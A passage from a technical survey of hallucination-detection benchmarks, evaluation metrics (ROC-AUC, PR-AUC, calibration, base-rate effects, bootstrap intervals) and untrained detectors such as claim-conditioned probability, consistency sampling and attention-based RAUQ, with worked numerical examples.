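Most of these stored answers came from models that few people would choose today. GPT-3.5 generated all the answers in HalluEntity, and the conversations in AuthenHallu date from April to August 2023. The models in HalluHard's first results have also been superseded, but researchers can run newer models on the same prompts. Adding newer models' answers to a detector benchmark also requires labelling those answers.

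The base rate of hallucination is the first part of a benchmark to go out of date, because it depends on which model wrote the answers. On the same FaithBench passages, the share of summaries with an unwanted hallucination ranged from 39% for GPT-4o to 74% for Command-R. Fan and colleagues note that the rate on LongFact's prompts has dropped to around 1% for the GPT-5 family. A detector tuned on answers with many errors will raise too many false alarms on answers with few errors.

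Newer models also make different kinds of errors. Models with web search make up fewer references but still misreport what their sources contain, and the GPT-3.5 biographies can't be used to test whether a detector catches that. A detector developed only on text from 2023 might do well on those biographies by catching crude fabrications that newer models seldom produce.

GPT-3.5's biographies are also less useful for testing white-box detectors. The model is closed, so Yeh and colleagues computed uncertainty scores for the biographies with 17 other models. Those scores measure another model's uncertainty about the text rather than GPT-3.5's uncertainty when generating it. MUCH avoids this problem because anyone can still run the four models that generated its text.

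Old answers remain useful for comparing methods. If one formula beats another on all four of MUCH's models, that is decent evidence that it is the better formula, but weak evidence of how many errors either would catch in a much stronger model's output.

### Which set for which question

- **Comparing formulas based on token probabilities:** MUCH, for short answers.
- **Finding the wrong word or date in a biography:** HalluEntity, with the position check described above.
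- **Checking long answers against the web:** FaStfact-Bench.
- **Catching contradictions across a long text:** LHD, which labels sentences and not claims. Its subjects also come from three bands of frequency in Wikipedia, so it can show whether a detector does worse on obscure ones.
- **Checking answers against a document:** RAGTruth for a large set with human labels, FaithBench for hard cases and TRIVIA+ for long documents or noisy labels.
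- **Estimating how often real chats go wrong:** AuthenHallu, for whole replies from 2023. It can't show whether a detector finds the right claim.
- **Measuring how often a new model hallucinates:** FACTORY for single long answers and HalluHard for conversations with citations.

Several of these sets can't, on their own, test whether a detector transfers to a different kind of prompt. HalluEntity has only biographies, and FaithBench has only summaries. Researchers can use MUCH to train on one language or model and test on another, but all its prompts are short factual questions.

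When a detector is trained on one benchmark and tested on another, a change in its score is hard to explain because the benchmarks can differ in several ways. HalluEntity and MUCH differ in subject, answer length, labelled unit, labeller and answering model. If a detector's score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 between them, any of these five differences could be responsible.

A cleaner test changes only the prompts and keeps the answering model, the splitter and the labeller fixed. FACTORY is a good source of prompts because it covers many topics and people have already removed the faulty ones. HalluHard's legal and medical questions differ more from biographies. The answers would still need labels. In the FACTORY study, a person took about 12 minutes to check the claims in one sentence, so 500 sentences would take about 100 hours.

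## Scoring a detector

A detector gives each claim a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger a warning. The made-up example below lists ten claims, three of them hallucinated, in order of their detector scores.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.81 | correct |
| C | 0.74 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.60 | correct |
| E | 0.55 | correct |
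| F | 0.41 | hallucinated |
| G | 0.33 | correct |
| H | 0.20 | correct |
| I | 0.12 | correct |
| J | 0.05 | correct |

Suppose the detector flags every claim that scores at least 0.7, which means A, B and C.

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated: 2/3, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags: also 2/3, because it misses F.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags: 1/7, or 14%.

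With a threshold of 0.4, the detector also catches F, so recall rises to 100%. But it now flags D and E too, so precision drops to 3/6 and the false positive rate triples to 3/7.

### Scoring the whole ranking

Two common metrics need no threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated claim scores higher than a random correct one. The list has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. A outscores all seven correct claims, C outscores six and F outscores four, so ROC-AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls.

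PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to estimate it is to go down the list, note the precision at each hallucinated claim, and take the average. Here the precisions are 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/6 at F, which gives 0.72.

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC weigh mistakes differently. Swapping B and C, which puts two hallucinated claims first, raises ROC-AUC to 18/21, and so does swapping E and F instead. PR-AUC rises to 0.83 after the first swap but only to 0.76 after the second. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in general that PR-AUC rewards corrections near the top of the list most. PR-AUC therefore suits a tool that shows readers only its most confident warnings, but it suits a medical checker less well if missing an error does more harm than a false alarm.

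McDermott and colleagues reject the claim, made in many papers, that PR-AUC is the better metric when positives are rare. They also show that PR-AUC can favour groups with a high base rate. In one simulation, 5% of the cases in one group were positive and 1% in the other. Tuning for PR-AUC improved the ranking in the first group and, in one version of the test, made it worse in the second. Similarly, a developer who tunes a detector on biographies of both famous and obscure people could improve its warnings about the obscure people but worsen those about the famous ones.

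ROC-AUC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Obeso and colleagues tested detectors on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and two untrained methods both had a ROC-AUC of 0.71. At thresholds that flagged 10% of the correct entities, one caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and the other 39%. Their best trained detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 but missed 28% of the hallucinated entities at the same false positive rate.

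### What the base rate does

The best method that Dentan and colleagues tested on MUCH was CCP, which is untrained. It caught 48% of hallucinated claims while flagging 10% of correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, depends on how many of all the claims are false. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, it catches 144 and wrongly flags 70, so its precision is 144/214, or 67%. If only 100 are false, it catches 48 and wrongly flags 90, and precision drops to 48/138, or 35%. The formula for a labeller's flags, $br/(br + (1-b)f)$, gives the same results, with $b$ as the base rate, $r$ as the detector's recall and $f$ as its false positive rate.

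A stricter threshold raises precision but catches fewer hallucinated claims. Dentan and colleagues report that CCP can reach 80% precision on MUCH, where the base rate is roughly 30%, if it catches only 23.5% of the hallucinated claims. With the same threshold and a base rate of 10%, precision would be about 51%.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it only compares hallucinated claims with correct ones. Suppose the invented list contained a second copy of every correct claim, with the same scores. The base rate would fall from 30% to 18%. A, C and F would outscore 14, 12 and 8 correct claims, which is 34 of the 42 pairs, so ROC-AUC would still be 0.81. The precisions at A, C and F would become 1/1, 2/4 and 3/9, so PR-AUC would fall from 0.72 to 0.61, although the detector hasn't changed.

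This assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. They may not, since models that make fewer errors also tend to make different kinds of errors.

### Adjusting PR-AUC

A PR-AUC of 0.64 means little without the base rate. A detector that guesses flags claims at random, so at any threshold the share of its flags that are right is about $b$, and its PR-AUC is about $b$ too. A perfect detector scores 1. To put guessing at 0 and perfection at 1, subtract $b$ and divide by the distance that is left:

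$$\text{adjusted PR-AUC} = \frac{\text{PR-AUC} - b}{1 - b}$$

After adjustment for the base rate, a PR-AUC of 0.64 becomes 0.49 when the base rate is 30% and 0.10 when it is 60%. CCP's PR-AUC on MUCH is 0.639, or about 0.48 after the same adjustment.

The adjustment doesn't remove every effect of the base rate. On the invented list it gives 0.60, and on the version with the extra correct claims it gives 0.53. A formula from McDermott and colleagues explains the gap. Pick a random hallucinated claim and set the threshold at its score. Let $f$ be the false positive rate at that threshold and $q$ the share of all claims flagged. Then, averaging over the hallucinated claims,

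$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f}{q}\right]$$

Putting this into the adjustment cancels the factor $1-b$ and leaves

$$\text{adjusted PR-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f}{q}\right], \qquad q = b\,r + (1-b)\,f$$

The base rate is still there, inside $q$. When hallucinated claims are rarer, $q$ is usually smaller and the adjusted score drops.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, object to the adjustment for another reason. Even the worst possible ranking, with every correct claim above every hallucinated one, has a PR-AUC above 0:

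$$\text{minimum PR-AUC} = 1 + \frac{(1-b)\ln(1-b)}{b}$$

This minimum is 0.17 at a base rate of 30% and 0.05 at 10%. After the adjustment, the worst possible scores are −0.19 and −0.05, so the lowest score still depends on the test set's base rate. Boyd and colleagues prefer to subtract the minimum instead of $b$. The worst ranking then always scores 0, but guessing scores 0.16 at a base rate of 30% and 0.05 at 10%, which makes it harder to tell whether a detector beats guessing.

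Recomputing the curve gives a fairer comparison between test sets. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference base rate and put it into the precision formula at every threshold, keeping the measured recall and false positive rate. The two versions of the invented list then get the same PR-AUC. This method requires every claim's score, or at least the full curve. The adjusted PR-AUC is an aid for reading the many papers that publish only a PR-AUC and a base rate.

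### Calibration and thresholds

If a detector gives 100 claims a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are false, it is calibrated at that score. Calibration matters when people read the score as a probability. Neither AUC measures it, and halving every score in the invented list would leave both AUCs unchanged.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the claims into bins by score, find the difference between the average score and the share of false claims in each bin, and average these differences, giving larger bins more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's score and its label, with 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct, so lower is better. On the invented list it is 0.19. A detector that gave every claim a score of 0.3 would get 0.21, which is almost as good, even though it wouldn't distinguish hallucinated claims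 from correct ones.

A detector can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues found that the PageRank score gave the best ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about science and geography, though its calibration error was consistently above 0.6. Most of the other scores they tested on claims were better calibrated, but rarely had an error below 0.1.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 30%, 80% of the claims that a detector scores at 0.8 might be false. If the base rate falls to 10% and nothing else changes, only about 51% of the claims with that score will be false.

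A threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfect. If a detector scores false claims in biographies from 0.6 to 0.9 and correct ones from 0.1 to 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If every score is half as large on legal questions, the false claims still outrank the correct ones and ROC-AUC is still 1, but no score reaches 0.5, so the detector flags nothing.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how closely a threshold chosen on one set of questions achieves its target recall on another. They chose thresholds on 500 questions to hit target recalls from 0 to 1, then measured the recall on 1,000 trivia questions. When the 500 were other questions from the same trivia set, most methods missed the target by less than 0.05 on average. When they were school mathematics problems, the average miss was as large as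 0.30, though a few methods did well with either set. The answers were short and had one label each, so results may differ for long answers.

Recalibrating on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. One variant of the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had a low calibration error on familiar data, but did worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems.

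A test on unfamiliar prompts should use the threshold chosen on familiar prompts and report the resulting recall and false positive rate. A developer who can label a few hundred claims from responses to the unfamiliar prompts can then choose a new threshold and test it on a separate sample.

### Claims, answers and prompts

Most evaluations pool the claims from all answers and compute one score, so longer answers count for more. If nine answers have 5 claims each and a tenth has 45, the tenth supplies half of the claims.

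Pooling can also give a high ROC-AUC to a detector that can't tell false claims from correct ones within a single biography. Suppose a biography of a famous person has 10 claims, 1 of them false, and a biography of an obscure person has 10 claims, 8 of them false. A detector gives every claim in the first a score of 0.2 and every claim in the second a score of 0.8. The pooled set has 99 pairs of a false and a correct claim, of which the detector ranks 72 correctly and ties 25. Counting a tie as half, its ROC-AUC is 0.85.

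Mixing groups with different base rates affects ROC-AUC, even though the base rate of a single uniform set doesn't. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) re-examined ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal numbers, on RAGTruth with one label per answer. Its ROC-AUC on Llama-2 7B's answers was 0.73 overall, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 (worse than guessing) on turning structured data into text. Llama-2 7B had hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers and in about half of the others. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71 overall.

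One remedy is to compute ROC-AUC within each answer and average the results. ROC-AUC is undefined for answers with no false claims or only false claims, so the average leaves them out and should accompany the pooled figure rather than replace it.

Scores for whole answers hide even more. Suppose a detector scores how likely each claim is to be false, and it gives 1 to an answer's five true claims and 0 to its five false ones. Its average score is 0.5 and half the claims are false, so it looks perfectly calibrated for the answer despite being wrong about every claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reported a milder case with a method that asks a model whether each of its claims is true, given the surrounding context. On Mistral 7B's biographies, the calibration error was 8.3% for whole answers and 24.8% for claims. Bouchard and colleagues compared two ways to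 predict the share of correct claims in GPT-4o mini's biographies. Measuring the similarity between repeated biographies worked almost as well as averaging the scores from their best claim-level method (correlations of 0.67 and 0.70), although the similarity measure gives no scores for individual claims.

Claims in the same answer aren't independent. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that a claim by a Qwen3 model was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was too, with higher ratios for larger models. Part of this effect comes from subjects on which a model has no knowledge. The ratio was only 1.08 to 1.71 in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

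Correlation between claims in the same output makes a test set less informative than its number of claims suggests. If a test set has 100 biographies with 25 claims each, and the labels of any two claims in the same biography have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 claims estimate the base rate only about as precisely as 735 independent claims would. The confidence interval should then be 1.8 times as wide as it would be if all the claims were independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. In another reading test the difference was only 10%, so the size of the correction has to be measured for each test.

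For a detector, the simplest way to do this is a bootstrap over prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Take every answer to each drawn prompt and every claim in those answers. If a prompt comes up twice, its claims count twice.
3. Compute the metric.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

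MUCH has up to eight answers per question, and these must be drawn together, so there are at most about 800 independent units, not 20,751. Two detectors can be compared by computing the difference between their scores on each draw. Because detectors tend to make errors on the same prompts, the interval for the difference is usually narrower than one would expect from their separate intervals.

Resampling by group often widens the interval without changing the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling by group made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the four models kept the same order in all 10,000 draws. Even grouped intervals can mislead when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas, including the one for grouped questions, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

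### Leaks between training and test data

If a random split puts some claims about Wren in the training set and others in the test set, a trained detector can learn that claims about Wren tend to be true. It will then do better in the test than it would on claims about a person who isn't in the training set. Boyd and colleagues describe the same problem in biology, where parts of one protein can end up in both sets, so the test no longer measures how well a program handles new proteins.

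The split should therefore keep all answers to a prompt, and any other prompts about the same person or event, on the same side. A biography of Wren and a history of St Paul's Cathedral share many facts even though their prompts have few words in common.

A detector can also rely on the prompt's template instead of signs of hallucination. The data task in RAGTruth uses JSON prompts, and a simple classifier that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2 7B's internal activations recognised them perfectly. A detector trained on all three RAGTruth tasks can therefore learn to flag answers to JSON prompts, and it will score well for doing so on a test set with the same mix of tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with rules that use only surface features like the prompt's format. For biographies, the rules could use a claim's position in the answer or how well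 known the person is.

Choosing settings on the test data is another kind of leak, and it also affects untrained methods. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. The threshold, the layer to read and the rule for combining token scores all have to be chosen on data separate from the test set.

### Running cost

CCP's ROC-AUC on MUCH was 0.772. Token entropy, a much simpler score based on the spread of the token probabilities, got 0.737. CCP took 124% of the time the models had needed to write the answers, and token entropy took 0.5%. Whether a gain of 0.035 justifies more than doubling the computing time depends on the use, so readers need both the ROC-AUC and the computing time to judge.

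Methods that ask the model for more text can take far more computation. By Bouchard and colleagues' formulas, comparing each claim in a 25-claim answer with ten further answers takes 11 extra calls to a language model and 250 comparisons by an entailment model. Turning each claim into a question and answering it several times takes 176 extra calls, and this method ranked the claims less well in their tests. The simplest detectors in Obeso and colleagues' study use numbers that the model computes anyway, so they add almost no computation, and their main expense is the labelled training data.

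A detector's reported running time should include the time spent splitting the answer into claims, which some published timings leave out. Dentan and colleagues suggest reporting running time as a percentage of the time needed to generate the answer, and think it must be at most a few percent for real-time use.

### A minimum report

Anyone who publishes a result for a detector should give at least:

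- The number of prompts, answers and claims, and the base rate. An estimate of the errors in the labels belongs here too.
- ROC-AUC and PR-AUC over all claims, the adjusted PR-AUC, and the average ROC-AUC within answers.
- Precision at a stated recall, for example 50%, with the false positive rate, so that readers can work out the precision at their own base rate.
- The threshold, the data it came from, and the calibration error if users will see the scores as probabilities.
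- A 95% interval for each figure, from resampling prompts.
- What the split kept apart (people, topics, templates) and how well a rule based on surface features did.
- Running time as a share of writing time, extra model calls per answer, and the cost of any training labels.
- All the accuracy figures again for each domain and each language, with the base rate of each.

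## Detectors that need no labelled claims

An untrained detector scores claims without learning from claims labelled true or false. Choosing a threshold still takes some labels, but far fewer than training does. Fadeeva and colleagues get these labels from a validation set. Most untrained detectors estimate how uncertain the model was. Some use numbers the model computed while writing, and others have the model write more answers and check how well they agree.

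### Combining token scores

The simplest detectors use the probabilities of the tokens in a claim. Suppose a claim has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. There are several ways to turn them into one number:

- The product is 0.144.
- The mean is 0.63.
- The minimum is 0.2.
- The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, is 0.52. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this, or 1.9.

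The mean partly hides the doubtful token, since three tokens at 0.63 would give the same mean. The minimum depends only on the least probable token. The product depends on every token, but it falls as claims get longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 have a product of 0.12, which is lower than 0.144 even though none of them is doubtful. The geometric mean corrects for length.

In practice, the product works at least as well as the alternatives. It did best of the four rules that Dentan and colleagues compared on MUCH. Fadeeva and colleagues also preferred it, but its ROC-AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 or 0.65 for the other rules, and each figure had a margin of about 0.03. The product's bias against long claims may do little harm, because a longer claim has more parts that could be wrong.

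Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.4 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.6, the entropy is 0.67. If sixty alternatives share that 0.6 equally, the entropy is 3.13, although the chosen token's probability is the same. To score a claim, Fadeeva and colleagues take the highest entropy among its tokens, which worked noticeably better than taking the average in their early experiments.

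A detector can also ask the model whether a claim is true and use the probability of the reply "True" as its score. This takes a second run of the model. On English biographies written by four models, this method's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.61, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of token probabilities.

### Claim-conditioned probability

A low token probability doesn't always mean that the model was uncertain about a fact. Suppose a model has written "He became professor of astronomy in" and the next word is "1650". That word may have a low probability because the model also gave some probability to continuing with the place instead of the year. Probability may also be split between two words that mean the same, such as "appointed" and "named". The claim is no more likely to be false in either case, but it is if the probability is split between two years, such as 1650 and 1657.

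Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, tries to isolate this last kind. It is the probability of the meaning that the model expressed, given the type of claim it was making:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{type}, x_{<j}) = \frac{P(\text{meaning}, \text{type} \mid x_{<j})}{P(\text{type} \mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j$ is the word and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, the numerator is the probability of the meaning, which the detector computes by adding up the probabilities of all the words that would express the same meaning. The denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all the words that would make the same type of claim.

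An entailment model sorts the words into these groups:

1. The detector takes the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote.
2. It puts each alternative in place of the original word, after the earlier words of the same claim.
3. The entailment model compares each new version with the original. An alternative that implies the original has the same meaning. One that contradicts it has a different meaning but makes the same type of claim. If the verdict is neutral, the alternative belongs to another type of claim, and the detector ignores it.

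The formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E} p_k + \sum_{k \in C} p_k}$$

where $E$ contains the original word and the alternatives that imply it, and $C$ contains those that contradict it. Very common words such as "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. The claim's score is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words, so a high score means that the claim is doubtful.

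In this invented example, the model gives "1650" a probability of 0.30 in both cases.

| Next word | Compared with "1650" | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | original word | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1657 | contradicts | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 1661 | contradicts | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| London | neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **CCP** | | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 0.30/0.33 = 0.91 |

A detector based on plain probability would treat the two cases alike. CCP shows that the model was unsure of the year in the first case, and in the second was mostly unsure whether to give a year at all. CCP also adds together the probabilities of synonyms and leaves out neutral words. If "appointed" has a probability of 0.4, its synonym "named" 0.3 and the neutral "born" 0.3, the CCP of "appointed" is 0.7/0.7, or 1.

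CCP would help less with the sentence that Mistral 7B actually wrote, which begins "In 1650". The entailment model would probably classify "In 1657" as a contradiction, although that date could have begun a true sentence about something else. CCP's derivation assumes that each meaning belongs to one type of claim, but a date at the start of a sentence could belong to many.

CCP's performance also depends on how much text the entailment model is given. On biographies by Vicuna 13B, its ROC-AUC was 0.66 when the context was only the earlier words of the claim, but 0.59 when it was the whole sentence up to the word being scored. The score fell because the two versions being compared then shared so much text that the entailment model too often classified one as implying the other.

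An automatic checker with access to Wikipedia labelled the claims in English biographies written by four models. Against these labels, CCP's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, which was 0.04 to 0.07 above the next best method for each model. On 100 claims labelled by people, CCP scored 0.78 and the checker scored 0.72. This doesn't establish that CCP is better than looking claims up, because the sample contained only about 30 false claims and ROC-AUC favours graded scores over the checker's yes-or-no verdicts.

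Shelmanov and colleagues also found that CCP was the best untrained method on biographies. Its PR-AUC on Mistral 7B's answers was 0.496, compared with 0.416 for the highest token entropy. Random guessing would give 0.291, so the base-rate-adjusted figures are 0.29 and 0.18.

### CCP on MUCH, and what it costs

Dentan and colleagues compared five untrained methods on the short answers in MUCH. One of them, SAR, gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

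| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Running time as a share of writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.732 | 0.582 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the token written | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

CCP ranks claims best, but at 80% precision it finds only 23.5% of the false ones. Using 24 alternatives for each token instead of 10 raised its ROC-AUC by just 0.003 but increased its running time to 197%.

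The running time of 124% from MUCH is about 14 times as high as two other measurements and is hard to reconcile with them. Shelmanov and colleagues report that CCP added 8.6% on 800 longer texts by Mistral 7B. Fadeeva and colleagues got almost the same result on biographies by that model, where the time rose from 18.5 to 20.1 seconds.

The entailment model and the number of alternatives per position don't explain the difference, because Fadeeva and colleagues and Dentan and colleagues used the same model, with about 350 million parameters, and ten alternatives. Claim splitting doesn't explain it either, because it took only 6 of the 3,416 seconds on MUCH.

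Batching is one possible cause. Fadeeva and colleagues processed each biography in a single batch, which lets a graphics card make many comparisons at once. An answer of about 25 tokens offers far fewer. The hardware also differed, and two of MUCH's four models are much smaller than Mistral 7B, so they probably write faster, which makes the same checking time larger relative to generation time. Dentan and colleagues also changed the input to the entailment model. Because MUCH's fragments often mean little on their own, they supplied the eight tokens before and after each word instead of the earlier words of the claim. But CCP took even longer when they supplied only three tokens on each side, so longer input doesn't seem to be the main cause.

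Neither team explains the gap, and finding its cause would require timing both versions on the same answers and the same machine. Whatever the cause, a smaller entailment model might take less time. Fadeeva and colleagues tried one with 22 million parameters, which added only 3% to the running time and ranked claims equally well.

### Comparing several answers

Consistency methods need no token probabilities. They have the model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the other answers support each claim in the original. If the model has reliably learned the date of Wren's appointment, the date should usually stay the same. Otherwise, it may be 1650 in one biography and 1661 in the next.

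SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) made this approach popular. It compares an answer with further samples from the same model, using a separate model to judge how well they match. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues adapted another method, semantic entropy, to claims in long answers. A language model turns each claim into a question, such as "When did Wren become professor of astronomy at Gresham College?", and the original model answers it several times. The method groups answers that have the same meaning, so "1657" and "He took the chair in 1657" count as one, and computes the entropy over the groups. Five matching answers give an entropy of 0, and five different ones give 1.61.

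Bouchard and colleagues compared many such methods in 2026. They describe every method as three stages: splitting the answer into sentences or claims, scoring each one, and combining the scores if the user wants one for the whole answer. Their simplest claim-level method needs only the original answer's claims. For a claim $s$ and $m$ further answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it computes

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } s)$$

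If an entailment model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for five answers, the claim's confidence is 0.4.

A more elaborate method extracts claims from all the answers, builds a graph that links each claim to every answer that entails it, and scores each claim by how central it is in the graph. A claim scores well if many answers support it and those answers also share other claims.

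They tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote ten further answers per prompt. The ranges below cover the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | ROC-AUC, biographies | ROC-AUC, science and geography |
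|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| A question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best method for sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The graph method had a slightly higher ROC-AUC in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.009. It also had more chances to score well, because the table reports the best of five graph measures but the best of only three ways to compare a claim with an answer. The simpler method had the higher PR-AUC in all ten combinations. For an answer with 25 claims, the graph method needs 31 extra calls to a language model and about 750 entailment comparisons, compared with 11 and 250 for the simpler method, so its small lead in ROC-AUC hardly justifies the extra computation.

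The question method did badly partly because many atomic claims are hard to turn into good questions. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was her profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so different answers don't show that the claim is false. "Was she an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues worked with larger units that contained several atomic claims and got better results, so the low scores here may not apply to their original method.

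Comparing claims with whole answers also gives a true claim a low score if the other answers don't mention it, which could easily happen to Wren's professorship in a short biography. Counting only contradictions would avoid this, but Bouchard and colleagues found that it ranked claims less well for every model on both datasets. On average, a claim's absence from the other answers therefore seems to be evidence that it is false, perhaps because models tend to repeat facts they have learned well.

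They found almost no benefit from more than five further answers. They also tried deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. The edited answer contains much less, and readers can't see where the model was unsure, so the software that accompanies the paper also reports the original answer and every claim's score.

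The science and geography prompts cover the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so these results come from well-documented topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash split and labelled all the answers, including its own. The study left out claim-level methods that use token probabilities, while Dentan and colleagues left out methods that need several answers. Comparing 0.79 here with CCP's 0.772 on MUCH would therefore give only weak evidence about which approach is better.

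Consistency methods may need changes for texts whose facts depend on each other. On LHD, the benchmark of long articles by Li and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT had a sentence-level F1 score of 58.2 and semantic entropy scored 56.1, while their method scored 72.4. It extracts facts from the original article and five other articles, links facts that share a name or detail, and compares the ones that match. A language model separately checks facts that have no match, and without this check the score fell to 63.8.

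Most of the improvement came from false facts whose supporting facts were at least three links away, where the new method scored 77.5 and the next best 67.2. For facts that depended on no others, it scored 62.0, the same as several older methods. Li and colleagues measured these distances in their method's own graph, which may favour the method. They also used a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures similarity between sentences rather than entailment, so a stronger version might have narrowed the gap.

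### Using attention in a single pass

Sampling five more answers takes several times as much computation as writing one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAUQ, which combines attention weights with token probabilities. It needs only the original answer and adds less than 1% to the computation.

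Researchers noticed that in a few attention heads, the weight on the immediately preceding token tends to drop when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head gave fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight fell sharply. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid this pattern.

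RAUQ therefore picks one head in each layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the chosen head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The first token's confidence is its probability.

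Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.9 and the previous token's confidence is 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.7, the new confidence is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.73. If the weight drops to 0.1, the new confidence is 0.49. If the weight stays at 0.7 but the previous token's confidence is 0.2, the new confidence is 0.52. Low confidence in one token therefore lowers confidence in the next, which is useful because a model can make a wild guess and then continue from it with high probability. If it guesses the wrong college, for example, it may still give that college's city a high probability.

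For each layer, RAUQ averages $-\log c_i$ over the answer, then takes the highest layer average as the answer's score. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that it outperformed 15 other methods in tests with nine models and twelve datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation. But these tests score each answer as a whole, so they don't show whether RAUQ can find the false claim in a biography. A developer could instead average the token scores over each claim. This might give a useful signal, because Shelmanov and colleagues found that the attention weights of a small subset of Mistral 7B's heads correlated moderately with whether a token belonged to a false claim.

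RAUQ also needs attention weights, which many systems don't keep. Dentan and colleagues generated MUCH's answers with FlashAttention, a widely used and faster way to compute attention that doesn't let users retrieve the weights. They therefore consider attention-based methods inapplicable in most settings. If a developer has to switch to a slower method to get the weights, the overhead will be higher than 1%.

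### When the model is sure of a falsehood

All these methods can miss a falsehood that the model learned in training. Suppose the model gives the wrong date for Wren's appointment, 1650, a probability of 0.95 whenever it states the date. The token probability is high, and CCP is at least as high. If ten further answers all give a date, there is a 60% chance that all ten give 1650. More samples would only give a better estimate of the 0.95. RAUQ adds attention weights, but token probabilities are still a large part of its score.

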